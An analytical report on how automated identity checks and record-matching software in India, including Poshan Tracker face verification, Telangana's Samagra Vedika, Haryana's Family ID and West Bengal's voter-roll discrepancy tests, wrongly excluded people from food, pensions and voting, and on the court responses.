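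The official totals don't show how often this happens. The number of eligible people fell from 49.1 million in August 2025 to 47.3 million in December and 43.7 million in June 2026. Some of the fall is probably ordinary turnover, as children grow out of the programme and women stop nursing. The ministry may also have changed whom it counts. Another reply to parliament, in July 2026, used a total of 48.1 million, according to Kashmir Life's *Over 3,100 Anganwadi Centres in Jammu Kashmir Using Offline Poshan Tracker Mode*. Decode asked the ministry how many people the programme had permanently removed, but it did not respond.

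Counts of food handed out come closer to measuring what matters. More than 55 million people received supplementary nutrition on at least 15 days in May 2026, out of 89.3 million registered in all categories, according to Prokerala's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026). This count doesn't show whom the app turned away, but it can fall while verification rises. In the city of Indore, Kesharwani's *Anganwadis* reported that Aadhaar verification had reached 99.93% while nutrition coverage was falling.

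### The Decode investigation

Decode's reporting gives the most detailed account of what happens when a match fails. Its journalists interviewed more than 15 Anganwadi workers in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka, and obtained government documents through information requests. Workers said that supervisors pressed them to show "100% FRS [facial recognition system] completion" on the dashboard, and often told them to remove women who kept failing, at least three or four at each centre, and enrol others who could pass.

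One supervisor warned in a message that a centre's food supply for the next month would depend on how many people it had authenticated by face. Jharkhand's ration shops had much the same rule in 2017, which penalised dealers who served people without a scan.

Preeti (name changed by Rizwan), a pregnant woman in Bihar, was anaemic, and her doctor was worried about her diet. She went without rations for four months because her face did not match a photograph taken before her marriage. She twice travelled four kilometres to update the photograph, but officials told her each time that the server was down. Her baby was born healthy in December 2025, but her name was still missing from the roll when the story came out in March.

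Shyamla Devi, who runs a centre in Jharkhand, was told to remove at least four children after their mothers repeatedly failed the check. She still feeds them, and according to the Pulitzer Center, she shares food for 30 enrolled children among the 42 who come. Every child gets less as a result, though the data record no one at her centre as refused. Many centres in Jharkhand had received no supplies for two months, and workers there said women still had to come for face scans or risk losing their places.

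Decode also surveyed 163 workers. Three quarters reported frequent network failures during face checks, each attempt took more than three minutes, and two thirds said the system made their work harder.

The investigation doesn't show how common any of this is. Decode doesn't explain how it chose the workers, who have grievances of their own because the app also monitors their attendance and affects their pay. Rizwan's suggestion that more than a million women could be affected is based on eight removals at one centre and the assumption that a tenth of all centres are similar. Some cases also have more than one cause. For example, one mother's face no longer matched, but she also couldn't receive the password because her husband had the phone. Still, the interviews and messages are good evidence that some supervisors asked for deletions, and the ministry could show how common this was by publishing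 deletions with the reason for each.

### The ministry's case and its fixes

The ministry says the check removes duplicate and ghost entries and ensures food reaches the registered person. It also says that collecting food in person brings women into contact with health advice, and that the system "holds the field functionaries accountable". In *AI in Welfare Systems*, Tyagi (2026) points out that a face check needs only a smartphone and can help people whose fingerprints don't scan.

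Accountability is the best argument for removing the override. An Anganwadi worker controls both the roll and the food, so a dishonest one could register a mother who doesn't exist, sell the packets meant for her, and use the override to get past the face check. But the ministry has published no figure for fraud prevented, and Reetika Khera told Rizwan that nobody has reliable evidence of how much is stolen. Most workers also know the women they serve, so an honest worker learns very little from a failed match. The ministry could restore the override, require a reason for each use, and phone a sample of recipients to check for misuse.

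The government has instead changed the app so that it can match faces without an internet connection, which helps with the monthly check, and has let registered women who can't visit the centre nominate somebody to collect for them. Registration still depends on a password reaching a phone. One worker in Jharkhand, who earns Rs 10,500 a month, spends nearly Rs 1,000 of it taking women to an office 12 kilometres away where the signal is strong enough.

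Since 11 February 2026, workers have also been able to upload another document for pregnant and nursing women, such as a voter card or bank passbook, which a supervisor must approve. The change followed protests by nearly 10,000 workers in Karnataka and a meeting with ministry officials. But Aadhaar verification and face capture are still compulsory when a father or guardian registers an infant.

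The complaints helpline, 1515, operates in 17 languages. The Ministry of Women and Child Development told parliament in December 2025 that it had set up the helpline for workers' grievances (*Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme*, 2025). Preeti and other excluded women told Decode they had never heard of it. The ministry doesn't separate recipients' complaints from workers', so it can't say how many women called because they had been refused food. When an MP asked whether people without phones could still get every service, the minister answered in the same reply that the programme has "no entry barriers". None of the published fixes clearly allows a worker to give food to a registered woman who comes in person but whose face does not match.

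### The right to food and the right to another form of identification

India's Supreme Court treats the right to food as part of the constitutional right to life, and the National Food Security Act entitles pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children to free meals. Scroll.in has noted that the Act doesn't mention facial recognition. In *Automating Exclusion*, Kishwar and Goyal (2026) argue that the ministry has made a legal entitlement depend on a successful scan. They want the scan to be optional, with offline alternatives and published refusal rates.

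The government can cite the Supreme Court's 2018 Aadhaar judgment, which let it require the number for welfare. This defence is weaker for children, whom the court exempted. The government must also still meet the proportionality test by showing that no less intrusive measure would work. From December 2024 to June 2025, the ministry ran a less intrusive version with a bypass, and it has published no evidence that this version allowed fraud.

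The Supreme Court had decided *Pragya Prasun*, a case about customers who could not pass remote identity checks, a month before the ministry's order. The petitioners were acid-attack survivors and a blind man, according to CaseMine's *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*. They objected to "liveness" tests, which ask a person to blink or read from a screen to prove that the camera is filming a live person and not a photograph. The court held that the right to life includes digital access, The Tribune reported. Within two weeks, the Department of Telecommunications sent phone companies a circular, *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025).

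Women also have to blink at a camera for the Poshan Tracker, so the reasoning applies well to it. The orders themselves don't apply, because they concern customer checks and people with disabilities, and pregnancy is not a disability in law. A lawyer for a woman like Preeti could cite the principle that the state must design identity checks for the people who have to pass them, but would need a new ruling to apply it to food.

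Workers' unions have had some success in court. In July 2022 the Bombay High Court ordered that grain for Maharashtra's centres should not stop because of how the app worked (India Environment Portal, 2022). *Karnataka High Court Seeks State's Stand On Anganwadi Workers' Plea* (James, 2026) reports that a union petitioned the Karnataka High Court in 2025 to strike down the face requirement. At a hearing in April 2026, the union's lawyer said that poor rural connectivity made the scheme almost 90% ineffective. Official data for June put Karnataka's verification rate at 99.94%. The first figure is an advocate's estimate and the second is a count of registrations, so neither shows how many women went home without food. The court asked the state to look into the matter.

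The court listed the case for 1 June, and there has been no public sign of a ruling since. The ministry does not appear to have relaxed the requirement or published refusals since its August 2026 replies. The closest recent intervention came in a case about bank customers, in which the Delhi High Court warned in November that Aadhaar-linked facial recognition raises serious privacy concerns (Thapliyal, 2026, *Profiling Customers Through Facial Recognition Linked To Aadhaar Raises Serious Privacy Concerns*).

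## Matching records to decide who gets food in Telangana

The scanners in Jharkhand and the face checks for mothers test whether the person at the counter is the person on the roll. Telangana, a state in southern India, uses software called Samagra Vedika to check whether a household is too well off for subsidised grain. It searches government databases for cars, property, jobs and businesses that belong to the family. A household can lose its food because the software wrongly matches it to somebody else's car, whereas people at a ration shop lose theirs when a match fails.

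A household qualifies if it earns less than Rs 150,000 a year in the countryside or Rs 200,000 in a city, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). Nobody in it may own a four-wheeled vehicle, hold a regular job or run a business such as a shop or petrol pump. These rules are simple enough for a clerk to apply by hand, but working out which car belongs to whom is harder, and the state uses machine learning to do it.

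### How the software joins records

Telangana had joined 30 databases by 2020 (The Reporters' Collective, 2020), and they have no identity number in common. They hold more than 380 million individual records, according to Amnesty International, which studied the system in 2023. Every record has a name and address, but only some have a date of birth or a father's name. Clerks have also spelled, shortened and split the same names in different ways, so a search for exact matches would miss many true ones. Entity resolution addresses this by scoring how similar two records are.

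Posidex Technologies, a Hyderabad company, built the system. Neither Posidex nor the state has published the design, but Amnesty describes the usual stages of record matching. This example uses two invented neighbours, P. Venkata Ramana, who has a ration card, and P. Venkat Ramana Rao, who owns a car. Its scoring is much cruder than a commercial product's.

1. Cleaning. The software removes spaces and punctuation, which leaves PVENKATARAMANA and PVENKATRAMANARAO.
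2. Grouping. Comparing every pair among 380 million records would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons, so the software compares only records that already share something, such as a district. These two do.
3. Scoring. Turning one name into the other takes four single-letter changes, and the longer name has 16 letters, so the names score 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. The addresses differ only in the house number and score 0.9. The birth dates share only a year and score 0.5. If the name counts for 50%, the address for 30% and the birth date for 20%, the pair scores 0.745.
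4. Threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the software treats them as two men. With a threshold of 0.7, it treats them as one.
5. Clustering. The software gathers all the records it has linked into a single profile. If the car is in Ramana's profile, the rule about vehicles makes his household ineligible.

If the vehicle database doesn't record birth dates, the software scores the match on name and address alone. The score rises to 0.81, and the software treats the two men as the same person even at the stricter threshold, because it no longer has the field that told them apart.

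Raising the threshold can make the system miss records that belong to the same person. If another database lists Ramana as "P.V. Ramana", that name scores only 0.57 against the one on his ration card. His neighbour's name scores higher, so no threshold based on names alone could link Ramana's own records without also linking his neighbour's. A trained model can learn better weights from examples, but it can't recover information that the records lack.

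Small error rates also add up, because one wrong link is enough to disqualify a household. Suppose a match in any of ten databases can disqualify a household, and each person has a 0.5% chance of a false link in each database. If the errors are independent, one person has about a 5% chance of at least one false link, and a household with four adults has about an 18% chance. The risk is higher for larger families and for people with common names, which also cause errors when software matches names on voter lists.

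David Nolan of Amnesty argues that a state which has paid for such a system must show that the system finds enough fraud, and that this lowers the threshold for a match and produces more false matches. Amnesty points to Telangana's presentation to the World Bank, which covered savings first and false accusations much later. The incentive is real, but outsiders know neither the threshold nor the reasons for it, so they cannot tell whether the incentive influenced the state.

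### Syed Ali's car

Syed Ali pulled a rickshaw in Hyderabad. He and his wife, Bismillah Bee, lived with their family in three rooms in a slum, and official records listed them as below the poverty line. Their ration card let them buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 rupees in the market. The state cancelled the card in 2016. Bee applied for a new one and waited about four years. In 2021, the year her husband died of mouth cancer, the state rejected her application on the grounds that he owned a car.

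The car belonged to Syed Hyder Ali. Both parts of the rickshaw puller's name appear in the car owner's, so a method that compares whole words would rate the two names as very similar. The state has never disclosed what score the software gave the pair or whether it had a birth date to compare.

Bee had to prove that her husband did not own the car, which is harder than proving ownership. ASEEM, a Hyderabad non-profit, helped her get the car's registration number and trace the real owner. Officials then accepted that the software had made a mistake but still refused the card, this time because they said the family earned too much. Pulitzer Center reports that the family's income was within the limit. She also qualified as a widow over 60.

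Another Hyderabad woman, Maher Bee, applied in 2018 and was rejected in 2021 for the same reason. Her husband has a leg paralysed by polio and can't drive. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found her eligible, but she would have to wait until the state next issued cards. Meanwhile, she was paying ten rupees a kilogram for rice that she said dealers had siphoned from the ration system.

### From police profiles to ration cards

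Posidex first built Samagra Vedika in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. The Finance Ministry's Economic Survey praised the project in 2019. According to Deccan Chronicle, the survey described about 25 linked datasets, which included information on crimes, assets, utilities and subsidies.

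A low threshold for matching records does little harm in police work, because a detective who is given the wrong Syed Ali can drop the lead after a few enquiries. But if a ration office treats the same match as fact, a family loses its food. Telangana has not made public whether it changed the threshold when it moved the software from policing to rations.

Voter data was also repurposed. According to Sethi of The Reporters' Collective, the state's chief electoral officer confirmed in September 2025 that a facial recognition check for pensioners, developed with Posidex, had used voters' names and photographs. This continued from March 2019 to July 2021 without the election office's knowledge and affected 2.16 million voters.

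### Why officials seldom overruled it

Samagra Vedika's results were officially only advisory. Officials still had to verify applications physically, and they could depart from the software's result, but only if they gave reasons and evidence, which they didn't need to do to accept it. An official who overruled the software in an applicant's favor would also have to answer personally if the decision proved wrong, while one who accepted its result could blame the software.

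Many officials also believed the software was more reliable than they were. Officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective that they follow the algorithm because "people lie and hide their wealth". An official who thinks this way will learn little from a home visit. A family with no car outside might be poor or might be hiding the car, and the software has already listed the family as owning one. Research on human oversight gives other reasons to doubt that a human reviewer will catch such errors.

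Officials often did not make the visit. Telangana Today reported that in 2021 the state ordered field enquiries for pending applications, in which a revenue inspector would check each household and two more officers would review the recommendation. Bee was rejected that year, and she said no official had been to her house.

SQ Masood, an activist at ASEEM, said that local officials used to be able to give people an explanation but no longer could. When Masood asked how accurate the system was, the food department referred the question to the IT department, and the vendor gave no satisfactory answer.

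### What the Supreme Court ordered

From 2014 to 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and turned down 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The government at first called them all fraudulent. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of the cancellations, since the count begins two years before the system existed.

Masood took the cancellations to the Telangana High Court, which dismissed the case because the Covid lockdown had ended. But on 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to verify in the field every card it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016, about 1.9 million cards. It also ordered the state's chief secretary to explain what field checks, if any, had preceded the cancellations. The News Minute reported from the hearing that the cancellations were based on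 a computer algorithm that used 17 parameters.

The order covered every cancelled card, but the public results cover only applications for re-verification. By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications and processed 205,734, of which it approved 15,471, or 7.5%. No later figures are public, although Masood told South First (*Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, 2024) that the chief secretary had informed the court of about a million renewed applications. Masood took that number as proof that the technology had failed. It shows how many households wanted their cards back, but some of them may have been ineligible.

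Pulitzer Center concludes from the July figures that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. They don't show that, because three quarters of the affected households had not applied. Some of those households had probably died out, moved away or become better off. Others may never have learned of the order, as the state had not told them about the cancellation in the first place. The estimate depends heavily on what one assumes about the missing households:

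| Assumption | Wrongly cancelled cards | Share of 1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cards approved by July 2022 | 15,471 | 0.8% |
| Pending applications succeed at the same rate, and no other household was eligible | about 37,000 | 1.9% |
| Every cancelled card has the same error rate as the processed ones | about 143,000 | 7.5% |

The true share could also be above 7.5%. Officials from the government that had cancelled the cards judged the applications, and Bee's experience shows that some would replace one bad reason with another. They also judged households by their circumstances in 2022. A family that lost its card by mistake in 2016 and bought a car in 2021 would be rejected, while a family that had become poor after losing its card would be approved.

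Parasa (2024) cites press reports that the state cancelled 95,040 cards in Medchal district in 2016 and that re-verification later found about 983 eligible. The 983 must be a local figure, because the state total had already passed 15,000. If it is Medchal's, it is about 1% of the cancelled cards, but that isn't an error rate either without knowing how many households officials visited.

The state says that the software links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that officials have corrected most of these errors. This doesn't contradict the 7.5%, which measures successful applications. An application could also succeed because an income record was wrong or the household's circumstances had changed. It is unclear what the state counts as a case. If it means cancelled cards, less than 5% of 1.9 million is fewer than 95,000 households. If it means all households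 that the software examined, the number could be several times larger, and wrong links could account for a large share of the cancellations.

Visiting a random sample of 1,000 households whose ration cards had been cancelled would have settled much of this. A sample of that size would measure an error rate of 7.5% to within about 1.6 percentage points. Researchers in Jharkhand had done a similar survey. A court had ordered Telangana to visit all the households whose cards it had cancelled.

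### An audit that outsiders couldn't afford

Amnesty International spent 2023 trying to test the software itself. An auditor would ideally have the data, the documentation and the code, but the state had refused journalists' Right to Information Act requests for the code, saying the company had "rights over" it. The Act protects trade secrets unless the public interest in disclosure is greater, and Amnesty says the department never considered the public interest.

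Amnesty therefore planned to bypass the state and test EntityMatch, the general product on which Posidex had based Samagra Vedika. Researchers would invent records in the format Telangana used, with a known number of true duplicates, and run many variations through the program. This would show how many duplicates it found, how often it merged different people, and whether it made more mistakes with some groups than with others. But EntityMatch cost too much, so the audit ended there. Buyers might also have had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

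If outsiders had completed their audit of EntityMatch, they could have shown that it confuses certain kinds of names, but not how many families had lost food because of it. EntityMatch is not identical to Samagra Vedika, and its errors in Telangana depend on the state's records and the threshold chosen there. Counting those families requires access to the operator's data, which the auditors of Amsterdam's welfare model had.

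Posidex has a legitimate interest in keeping its code from competitors, but the public can get most of what it needs without seeing the code. The state could publish its threshold, the fields it compares and the error rate on a sample of matches checked by hand, and Posidex would lose very little. It could also give each rejected family the record that counted against it, which would have saved Bee the search for a registration number. Kumar Sambhav, one of the journalists who investigated these systems, goes further in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (Rebelo, 2025), arguing that courts, regulators and independent experts should be able to audit any code the state uses to change people's entitlements.

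Instead, officials invited Sambhav's colleague Tapasya to a demonstration in Hyderabad. It consisted of slides, shown at high speed, which she could not record or copy.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of the state's IT department, has defended the system by saying that the old in-person checks were opaque, depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. The state bought the software through an open tender, and several departments had tested it on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". Discretion does leave room for bribes, but the test results are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the departments looked for eligible people whom the system had rejected.

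The accuracy figures that officials have quoted don't fill that gap. Ranjan told an audience that the system could produce a person's digital footprint from a name alone with about 96% accuracy, and later told South First that its efficiency at filtering out spurious applications had risen from 84% to as much as 95%. The second figure seems to be the share of bad applications that the system catches, which doesn't measure how many good ones it rejects. Ranjan also said that journalists had found only one genuine applicant whom the system excluded. The journalists had confirmed three, and the state had approved 15,471 applications by July 2022, though some of those may have been unrelated to the software.

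### Haryana's living dead

Haryana, a state in northern India, built a similar system called Parivar Pehchan Patra, or Family ID. It links several databases into one record for each family, and the state uses these records to decide who gets pensions and other benefits. The database listed Dhuli Chand, a man more than 100 years old, as dead, and the state stopped his pension. In September 2022 he dressed as a bridegroom and rode a chariot to meet officials in Rohtak, with a band playing.

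Haryana's chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed through Family ID, or 70%, were eligible, The Reporters' Collective reported. This figure is much closer to an error rate than Telangana's 7.5%, because it is a share of all the pensioners removed and not only of those who applied to return. But it doesn't cover every decision the system made. The Reporters' Collective also found that Haryana declared more than 300,000 people dead over three years. Most of them presumably were dead, but thousands were not.

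Chand's error should have been among the easiest to correct, because a man recorded as dead can disprove it by walking into the office, whereas Bee needed a stranger's vehicle records. Yet in the village of Chhichhrana, where at least six families in one small locality lost pensions, people brought sworn statements that they were alive and still went without payment for six months. The database also listed an income of Rs 600,000 a year for a nine-year-old girl there. A check for impossible values, which requires no machine learning, would have caught that before anyone lost money.

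Sambhav and a colleague filed nearly 100 information requests to trace the problem, but were also refused the code on intellectual-property grounds. Rebelo writes that officials treated each case of a person wrongly recorded as dead as a routine clerical matter. A pensioner might eventually get a corrected record that way, but nobody had to ask how many other people the same fault had affected. Tamil Nadu, Karnataka, and Jammu and Kashmir have adopted similar family or citizen databases.

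### The ration cards of 2025 and 2026

Telangana kept using the Samagra Vedika software after its government changed in December 2023. South First reported in January 2024 that the state was using it on applications for new ration cards. It is uncertain whether the state also used it for the cards issued in 2025 and 2026. No published account of that round appears to name the system, and official descriptions emphasise the role of people.

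A minister promised that officials would identify beneficiaries through field-level verification, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana government to issue new ration cards from January 26* (2025). Deccan Chronicle says applications then went through ward-level scrutiny, field surveys and approval by the district's top official. But *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* reports that the teams that went door to door also looked at vehicles and electricity bills. Samagra Vedika holds both kinds of record, so it may have supplied the information the teams carried. If it did, the visits at least gave them a chance to find errors in those records, such as a car listed for a household that didn't have one.

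By 14 July 2025 the state had received 2,827,264 applications, approved 369,095 and rejected 16,391, according to The Hans India's *New Ration Cards*. Only about 4% of decided cases were rejections, but officials had yet to decide 86% of applications and may have approved the simple ones first. In August 2026 the state began giving existing cardholders "smart" ration cards with a QR code. There were 10.5 million such households, with 34 million members, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug*. Because these households already had ration cards, the new cards are little help in understanding how the state decided who qualified.

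The government's next plan relies far more openly on data. In May 2026 the chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered a "Unified Card" for every citizen, backed by AI-based profiles that would also help identify ineligible people, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Moots AI-Based Unified Card For Citizens In Telangana*. News On AIR's *Telangana CM orders officials to create "one stop multi purpose Unified Card"* (2026) says the system would "eliminate human interface" in welfare delivery. That would remove the home visits that the state relied on a year earlier and that the Supreme Court ordered in 2022.

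Reddy suggested giving every resident a state identity number, which could make matching safer. If departments recorded it correctly, they would no longer have to guess from names and addresses, but it would also make people easier to track across every database. Reddy also wants each new death certificate to reach the pension database automatically so that officials can act at once. This should work well if the certificate includes the dead person's number, but if it has only a name and address, officials could stop the pension of a living neighbour.

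## Software that questioned voters in West Bengal

In Telangana, a family could lose its food because software linked it to a stranger's car. In West Bengal, a state in eastern India with about 77 million registered voters, software put people's right to vote in doubt because it could not match them cleanly to their parents.

The Election Commission of India, the independent body that runs the country's elections, was carrying out a Special Intensive Revision, which rebuilds a state's voter list from scratch. It began in Bihar in June 2025. Voters there had to return a form, and those not on the state's 2003 list also had to produce documents. About 6.5 million of Bihar's 78.9 million voters were missing from the first draft of the new list, according to figures in the Supreme Court of India's *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (2026).

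The commission made the process easier when it extended the revision to 12 more states and territories that autumn. Voters no longer needed documents if they could trace themselves or a relative to a list from about 20 years earlier (2002 in West Bengal). The commission called this "mapping", and only about three million voters in West Bengal failed to find a link. Days before the forms were due, the commission began using software to check everyone else's links.

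### How the software tested family links

The Reporters' Collective pieced the process together from interviews with officials and from the app they used. It had four steps:

1. Reading. Software turned the printed 2002 rolls, most of them in Bengali, into a database.
2. Transliterating. Software rewrote the Bengali names in English letters.
3. Linking. Booth-level officers, who each look after the list for one polling station, matched voters to relatives on the old roll and typed the details into a phone app.
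4. Testing. Software flagged voters if their relative's name did not match the old entry, if more than six voters had linked themselves to the same ancestor, if a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older, if a grandparent was less than 40 years older, or if the voter's gender did not fit the name.

The commission called any failed test a "logical discrepancy". The age tests use subtraction and the family-size test uses counting, so neither involves AI. Reading printed pages normally requires a trained model, and transliteration may use one too. Comparing names means either checking for an exact match or calculating a similarity score like Telangana's, but the commission has not published its method or its threshold. It also has not explained how the software judged whether a name fits a gender.

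An honest voter can fail a simple check when software misreads a page. The commission sent a notice to Amartya Sen, the Nobel Prize-winning economist, because its database listed his mother as less than 15 years older than him. The Wire attributes the mistake to the Bengali numeral for 4, which looks like an English 8. If an old roll lists a mother as 41 and her son as 24, misreading 24 as 28 cuts the gap from 17 years to 13.

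Names caused far more flags than ages did. About 8.5 million voters, or 11% of the electorate, had a father's name that did not match. Even software that read 99% of letters correctly would get at least one letter wrong in about 14% of 15-letter names. Names that were read correctly could also fail to match. Many members of the Oraon tribal community spell their surname Xalxo in English, but The Reporters' Collective found that the software turned the Bengali spelling into Khalkho. The software also flagged people whose families had shortened Mohammed to Md or Chattopadhyay to Chatterjee.

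A senior state election official told The Reporters' Collective that nobody had tested the quality of the digitised rolls, which might be 95% or 60% accurate. In Madhya Pradesh, the same software flagged 23.5 million people, 41% of the state's voters. So high a share probably reflects poor records more than dishonest voters.

In November 2025 the commission told the Supreme Court that an older program, which looks for duplicate voters by comparing their details and photographs, gave variable results, and that many of the suspected duplicates were not duplicates. Eight days later the commission switched the program back on without the field checks that its own manual required.

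### Early motherhood and the 15-year rule

The rule about young parents flagged 1.08 million people in West Bengal. Some, like Sen, were flagged because of bad data, but the rule also flags people whose records are accurate, such as anyone born when their mother was 14.

This affects some communities much more than others. Suppose that 3% of voters in one community were born to mothers under 15, compared with 0.5% in another. Even with flawless records, the rule would wrongly flag six times the share of voters in the first community, although it applies to everyone in the same way. The Wire cites a national health survey in which nearly 2% of women aged 15 had begun childbearing, and reports that early marriage is common in the state's tribal areas. The survey is only a rough guide to how many voters the rule would wrongly flag, because it covers recent teenagers, and the mothers of today's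 voters gave birth at least 18 years ago.

The choice of a 15-year minimum gap also affects who is flagged. Officials in Uttar Pradesh, another state in the revision, described a minimum gap of 18 years for parents and 50 for grandparents. An 18-year minimum would also flag everyone whose mother gave birth at 15, 16 or 17. The commission issued no written manual, so voters could not know which limit applied to them, and nobody had to justify either limit.

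The Wire compared districts and found a correlation of 0.64 between flags for young parents and the presence of Scheduled Tribes, India's official category for tribal communities. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. Squaring 0.64 gives 0.41, so differences in tribal presence account for about 41% of the variation in these flags between districts. West Bengal has only about two dozen districts, so the correlation has a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

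A correlation between districts can't show which voters in them were flagged. In principle, every flagged voter in a heavily tribal district could be non-tribal. The correlation also can't separate early births from bad records. Kalimpong and Alipurduar, where The Wire found many flags for young parents, also had many mismatched names, so badly digitised rolls could explain both. Early motherhood is a plausible explanation because the rule is certain to catch such families, but the correlation adds only modest support. Asking a few hundred flagged voters when their mothers were born would be a much better test.

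### The commission's case

The commission argues that a voter list goes badly out of date in 20 years as people die, move and register twice. The commission also says it has a duty to keep non-citizens off the list. Some petitioners in the Supreme Court supported the revision and wanted it repeated regularly.

The most striking evidence comes from the family-size test. One person on the old roll had 389 voters linked to them, and another had 310. Seven people had more than 100, 50 had more than 20, and 8,682 had more than 10. Nobody has 389 children, so these records contain either fraud or very careless data entry, and the commission was right to investigate them.

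Families with more than 10 links contain between about 95,000 and 180,000 voters, or 4 to 8% of the 2.36 million people the test flagged. The Wire calls such cases microscopic because it compares the 2.36 million with 8,682 people, about 0.01% of the electorate. But those 8,682 people are the families' ancestors, and the people flagged appear to be voters linked to ancestors.

The other flagged voters, more than nine in ten, were in groups of seven to ten. Families of that size were fairly common in earlier generations, and voters could also link themselves to a grandparent. A grandmother with three children who each had three children could easily have nine voters linked to her. Setting the limit at ten would have removed over 90% of the flags and still flagged all of the commission's extreme examples. The Wire's district figures suggest that it would also have eased the burden on Muslim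 families, because they show a correlation of 0.80 between the Muslim share of the population and flags for family size.

### From 13 million flags to 2.7 million deletions

Most counts of the flagged voters fall between 12.5 and 13.6 million, although some are much higher or lower. The counts differ mainly because the commission kept changing the software and local officials cleared some small errors, so the total depended on the day of the count. Some counts also include "unmapped" voters, who had found no relative on the old roll. Adding up the flags from each test gives a higher figure than counting people, because one voter could fail several tests.

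| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| First total that The Wire reports | 16.3 million |
| Internal list, mid-December 2025 | 13.1 million |
| State officials' count, 2 January 2026 | 9.5 million |
| Summonses ready by 24 January, including the unmapped | over 15 million |
| Cases before judicial officers | about 6 million |
| Voters whom judicial officers removed | 2.7 million |

In early January, the commission told the press that it would summon 2.4 million of the flagged voters. Within weeks it had prepared several times that many summonses. It told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" because a constituency officer considered each case before signing.

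Two of those officers told The Reporters' Collective that, with a few deputies, they were signing 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. Five people sharing 4,000 notices over an eight-hour day would have 36 seconds for each. When asked whether this counted as applying one's mind, a senior state official called it "a question of degree".

Booth-level officers often knew the families and could have cleared many of the flags in seconds. One said that half the people summoned from their area need not have come. Another sent notices to everyone on the list, even when names differed by only a syllable, saying, "I will not risk it." Officials in Telangana had the same reason not to overrule the software.

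In January 2026 the Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the list of flagged voters so that people could check whether they were on it. About six million cases from the "logical discrepancy" list then went to judicial officers, who had decided 4.7 million of them by 31 March, according to The Statesman's *SC told 47 lakh ‘logical discrepancy’ cases adjudicated in West Bengal* (2026). Verdictum's *West Bengal SIR| Apex Court Sets Up 19 Appellate Tribunals* puts their pace at nearly 200,000 cases a day. At ten minutes per case, that would have required about 4,000 officers working full days.

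The judicial officers found 2,716,393 people ineligible, according to the commission's return, which The Wire obtained. That is about 45% of the cases. Press reports gave a rejection rate of 47%, and a lawyer told the Supreme Court in April that it was about 55%. More than 5.8 million other people had already lost their places on the electoral roll during the first stage, mainly because officials recorded them as dead, absent, moved or registered twice.

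The 2.7 million removals were about a fifth of the roughly 13 million flags. Even if every removal was correct, about four in five flags were false positives by the officials' own decisions.

The Wire classified the names on the commission's lists of removed voters and found that 70.2% were Muslim, compared with 23.6% of the electorate. On those figures, a Muslim voter was seven to eight times as likely as a non-Muslim to be removed at this stage. Classifying people by name produces some mistakes, but data on the individuals removed is much stronger evidence than a correlation between districts. It does not show whether anyone intended the disparity or how many removals were wrong. But Murshidabad and Malda, which have Muslim majorities, had unusually few unmapped voters, so most people there had managed to trace their families to the 2002 roll.

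Md Nehal Uddin Anwer, an accountant in Kolkata, received a notice that his father's name did not match the old roll. He took his father's exact 2002 entry, including the serial number, to the hearing and still lost his vote, The Wire (2026) reported. Md Shamim Akhtar, a retired air force officer in the same constituency, said he never received a notice or a hearing. Both men were linked to rolls for constituencies whose boundaries or numbers changed in 2008, which may have caused errors in the matching.

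### Appeals that came too late

On 10 March, the Supreme Court had ordered the creation of appellate tribunals, and retired high court judges sat on all 19. Voters had 15 days to appeal. The court declined in April to give the tribunals a deadline, according to Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR*. The court also ruled that people with pending appeals could not vote.

West Bengal voted on 23 and 29 April. The tribunals had cleared 1,607 people in time to vote, according to Devdiscourse's *Bengal SIR*, or about one in 1,700 of those the judicial officers had removed. A later ruling can put the others back on the roll for future elections, but it can't give them a vote in this one, whereas a family that wrongly loses its rations can at least receive money or grain afterwards.

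The court could have let people with pending appeals vote. Some ineligible people would then have voted, and nobody could have identified their ballots later. Barring everyone with a pending appeal risked excluding eligible voters, and the later results suggest that this was the larger risk. ThePrint's *Bengal SIR* (2026) reported that by 14 May the tribunals had decided 6,581 appeals and allowed 4,043, or about 61%. *West Bengal SIR* (Chatterjee, 2026), citing an official reply to an information request, reported that by 7 August they had decided 82,782, and that the voter ended up on the roll in 75,443 of those cases, or 91%.

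The 91% only approximates the success rate for removed voters, because the tribunals also hear appeals from people who want somebody else taken off the list, and the official table counts a voter who survives such a challenge as "included". Nobody has published separate figures for the two groups. In November the lawyer Prashant Bhushan told the Supreme Court that about 93% of decided appeals against deletion had succeeded, according to Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*, but he was appearing for the petitioners.

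It is tempting to apply the 91% to all 2.7 million removals. In Telangana the main obstacle to a similar estimate was that most affected households never applied for a review. That is less of a problem here, because removed voters had filed 2,221,118 appeals by September, according to the commission's figures in Roy, in *SIR did not affect electoral results*. If each came from a different person, about 82% of those removed had appealed. (A lawyer's estimate in August was far lower, at about 700,000.)

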